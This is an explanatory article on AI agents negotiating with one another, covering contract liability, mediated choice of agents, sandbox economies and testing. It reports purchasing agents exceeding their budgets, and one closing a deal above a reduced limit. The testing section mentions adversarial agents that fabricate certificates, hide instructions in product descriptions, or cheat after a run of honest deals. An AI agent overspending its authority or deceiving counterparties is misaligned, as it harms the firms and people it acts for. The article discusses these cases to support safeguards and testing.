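### A $900 purchase on a $500 budget

Suppose a small firm tells its agent to buy a printer for at most $500, and the agent agrees to pay $900 in a deal with a shop's agent. Some agents in *The Automated but Risky Game* overspent this way. Whether the firm has to pay depends mainly on what the shop knew.

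American law allows two programs to form a contract. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed their actions. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects such contracts if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The law generally treats the software as a tool of whoever uses it, not as a legal agent, which an employee can be. If a firm's software agrees to buy a $900 printer, the starting point is therefore that the firm has bought it.

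The $500 limit was a private instruction that the shop could not see. If a human buyer had exceeded such a limit, the firm would usually still have to pay, provided it had given the shop reason to believe the buyer had authority. The same reasoning suits software, because the firm chose the agent and could have added a spending check, while the shop could do neither.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It is a template that has no legal force until a country enacts it. It attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected result alone does not change this attribution. But the other party may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should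 have known that.

If the printer normally sells for $900, the shop had no reason to suspect a mistake and the firm must pay. If it normally sells for $300, the high price gave the shop reason to suspect one. The shop's case is even weaker if it had received a signed mandate with the $500 limit. Even then, the firm would have to show that it could not reasonably have expected the overspending, which becomes harder as more experiments show agents exceeding their budgets.

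It is less clear what a shop "knew" when none of its staff read the messages. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a similar question in *Quoine v B2C2* in 2020, after a fault on a trading platform led programs to exchange cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. The court looked at what the programmer had known and held that the platform had no right to reverse the trades. That approach suited programs that did exactly what their author had written. But a language model may mislead a buyer in a way nobody at the shop planned, so a court would learn little from what the programmer knew.

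Sellers also cannot simply disclaim responsibility for their software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after the chatbot on its website gave them wrong information about bereavement fares.

Consumers have some extra protection. In the European Union, a person who bought the printer online for private use could normally return it within 14 days, but a business has no such general right. The American uniform act lets individuals undo some of their own errors when dealing with a seller's software, such as a mistyped quantity, if the software gave them no chance to correct it. That rule does not clearly cover an error by the buyer's software. The firm could also try to recover the extra $400 from the agent's developer, subject to any limits on liability in their contract.

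Preventing these disputes costs less than resolving them. In the report by Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then notices the error and lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only at the start of the negotiation, so it closes the deal above the new limit. A second check just before committing would have prevented the purchase. A cooling-off period would also help, but the seller would have to hold the goods until it ended.

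Cryptography could protect the buyer without revealing its budget. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent prove that it has enough money without revealing how much. A similar proof could show that an order is within the agent's authority. A shop that required this proof would not receive one for the $900 printer, because that order exceeded the agent's authority.

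### Mediating the choice of agent

Contract law deals with a bad bargain after the agents have made it. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz propose intervening before the agents meet. Each firm chooses a model, a prompt and a set of tools for its agent, and the best choice depends on what the other firm sends. Madmon and Tennenholtz treat this choice as a game in its own right. A *mediator* is somebody who changes that game, for example by banning options, subsidising them or recommending a combination.

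In one of their examples, two parties, whom we can treat as a supplier and a buyer, bargain over a contract. Each can use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and the buyer can add a tool that looks up market prices. The tool makes the negotiation more efficient but shifts bargaining power to the buyer. The payoffs below are invented and net of costs, with the supplier's listed first.

| | Supplier: strong | Supplier: cheap |
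|---|---|---|
| Buyer: strong | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Buyer: cheap | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Buyer: strong, with tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Buyer: cheap, with tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

The supplier earns more with the cheap model whatever the buyer does, and the buyer always does best with the cheap model and the tool, so they end up with 3.90 each, or 7.80 in total. Both would do better with strong models and no tool, but neither would stick to that arrangement. The supplier, for instance, could raise its payoff from 3.91 to 4.84 by switching to the cheap model.

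If a platform bans the tool, both parties still choose cheap models. The supplier's payoff rises by 0.72 to 4.62, while the buyer's falls by 0.05 to 3.85. The total rises to 8.47, the highest in the table, but the buyer would vote against the ban. If the supplier paid the buyer 0.40, both would be better off than without the ban, with 4.22 for the supplier and 4.25 for the buyer. Without such a payment, a mediator that maximises the total may have to force the buyer to take part.

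Sometimes a mediator can settle a dispute just by promising money. In another example, two firms must choose between free text and structured messages for their agents. If both choose free text, the first firm gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose structured messages, the first gets 3 and the second gets 5. If their choices differ, each loses 2. The mediator promises a bonus of 8 to any firm that chooses free text when the other does not. Free text is then the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator pays nothing. The promise works only if the firms believe the mediator could pay, and the outcome favours the first firm. A mediator that instead tossed a coin to decide which format to recommend would give each firm 4 on average.

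Madmon and Tennenholtz also applied the idea to records of simulated bargaining between 13 language models. Without any intervention, each party would choose a particular Claude model. Restricting both parties to Google's Gemini family, excluding one outdated model, raised their combined payoff by about 11 percent. With that model included, the parties could also settle on a result worse than having no restriction. Recommending pairs of models, and offering vouchers if both parties followed the advice, raised the combined payoff by almost 30 percent. The gain was about three times the cost of the vouchers.

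All of these models are long out of date, and a mediator would need new measurements whenever developers released better ones. It would also have to verify that each firm was running the model it claimed. A platform that hosts the models can do this most easily, but it may also profit from selling them. Restricting firms to one developer's models also adds a risk that these payoffs don't include, because agents built on similar models are more likely to fail together.

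Whose welfare the mediator counts matters even more. A mediator that maximised the combined profit of two competing sellers would be running a cartel. The researchers acknowledge that mediation can hurt outsiders and suggest including them in the model as players. They also suggest requiring that nobody ends up worse off. The ban on the price tool fails that condition unless the supplier compensates the buyer. The researchers do not claim that every market needs a mediator, and their examples give no reason to impose one where firms can easily go elsewhere.

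### A separate economy for agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* uses the term *sandbox economy* for the markets in which AI agents trade with each other. It classifies these economies by whether they arise by accident or by design, and by how *permeable* they are, meaning how much they and the human economy affect each other. According to the paper, the likely default is an accidental and highly permeable economy, which in its extreme form would just be agents taking part in ordinary markets.

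A designed sandbox would partly separate the agent market from the human economy. Agents might trade in their own currency, which people could exchange for ordinary money only under supervision. A crash in agent prices would take longer to reach people's bank accounts. But a fully sealed sandbox would be useless, according to the paper, and a separate currency doesn't reduce physical dependence. If agents order crates with credits, the grocer still goes without them when the supplier fails to deliver.

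Inside the sandbox, the paper suggests auctions based on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's theory of equality. Every user receives the same amount of agent currency, and their agents bid for shared resources, such as computing power, data or a place at the front of a queue. The result should pass the *envy test*, meaning nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

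Suppose Ana and Ben have 100 credits each. Ana's agent buys a night of computing time for 70 credits, leaving her 30, and Ben's buys a priority place for 40, leaving him 60. Each user could have afforded exactly what the other has at those prices, so neither envies the other if the agents bid as their users wished. Envy can still arise when there is too little to choose from. If the only item for sale is one that both would give all their credits for, the loser will envy the winner.

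Agents could also pay each other to give way. In the paper's example, two people want the same holiday accommodation, and one person's agent withdraws in return for credits, which it later spends on something its user cares about more. In the experiment with a shared computing budget, such payments could have compensated users whose jobs other agents cancelled.

As the paper admits, equal budgets do not make the agents equally good. If Ben wanted the computing time most and would have paid 75 credits, but his agent stopped bidding at 50, he would envy Ana even though they started with the same budget. The scheme also leaves out people who have no agent or do not want one. It invites fraud too, because one person could run many agents to collect extra budgets. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could link more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, according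 to Reid and colleagues. If every agent received a budget, the average owner there would get about 88 budgets. The paper proposes requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person, through methods such as iris scans or vouching by people already verified, but users would have to give up some privacy.

A rich firm seems to have little reason to accept equal credits if it could buy the same resources with dollars. Each firm gains from connecting its agents to ordinary markets, and one firm's restraint would barely make the whole economy less permeable. The paper describes this as a collective action problem. The auctions look most workable where one body controls the resource and can insist on the rules. The paper's suggested pilots, which include a university's energy grid and a farming district's water supply, fit that description.

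The paper also recommends that the law treat a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, somewhat like a corporation. This could help when no single agent caused the harm. But unlike a corporation, a temporary group of agents from ten firms has no assets that a court can seize unless the law makes their owners contribute. The paper reports no trial of the auctions or of this rule.

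### Testing against an unknown agent

A firm cannot use any of these rules to predict how its own agent will behave with an unfamiliar one. Hammond and colleagues complain in their report for the Cooperative AI Foundation that developers build and test AI systems mostly in isolation, although the systems will increasingly interact. They want evaluations to cover how well models cooperate, which biases and weaknesses other agents could exploit, and dangerous abilities that appear only in groups, such as collusion. They also call for longer, more open-ended simulations and research into whether the results match behavior in real deployments.

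A firm can start by building a varied set of opponents. For the crate buyer, these might include copies of its own agent, a stubborn supplier, one that invents environmental certificates, and one that hides instructions in a product description. Another should behave honestly for twenty orders and then cheat on a large one, since testing single deals would miss that strategy. The tester should also change the buyer's authority halfway through a negotiation and check what the agent has leaked by the end.

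Agents seem to cope badly with hidden opponents. Reid and colleagues cite a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, in which agents playing the deceivers won 70 percent of games. In another study they cite, one persuasive adversary reduced the accuracy of a group debate by 10 to 40 percentage points. Neither involved commercial negotiation, but a supplier's agent may also have something to hide.

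Even a perfect record leaves some risk. If an agent fails with probability f in each independent test, the chance of n tests without a failure is

(1 − f)ⁿ.

An agent that fails 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 independent tests without a failure. So 300 tests without a failure are reasonable evidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent against the kinds of opponent tested, but not against a supplier's agent that uses a tactic the tester did not think of.

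Joint tests, in which several firms enter their real agents, would be more realistic, but a firm has reason to hide its agent's best tactics from future counterparties. Test results also become outdated. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests in a market with a handful of other agents, then six months later competes with dozens of faster ones for the same places. They recommend updating the simulations regularly and checking separately whether the agent's own behaviour has drifted.

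The less a firm knows about the other side, the more they think it should test what its agent can do rather than what it usually does. For the printer purchase, this means checking whether the payment system would allow a $900 payment. A hard $500 limit in that system works against any opponent, including one nobody thought to simulate.
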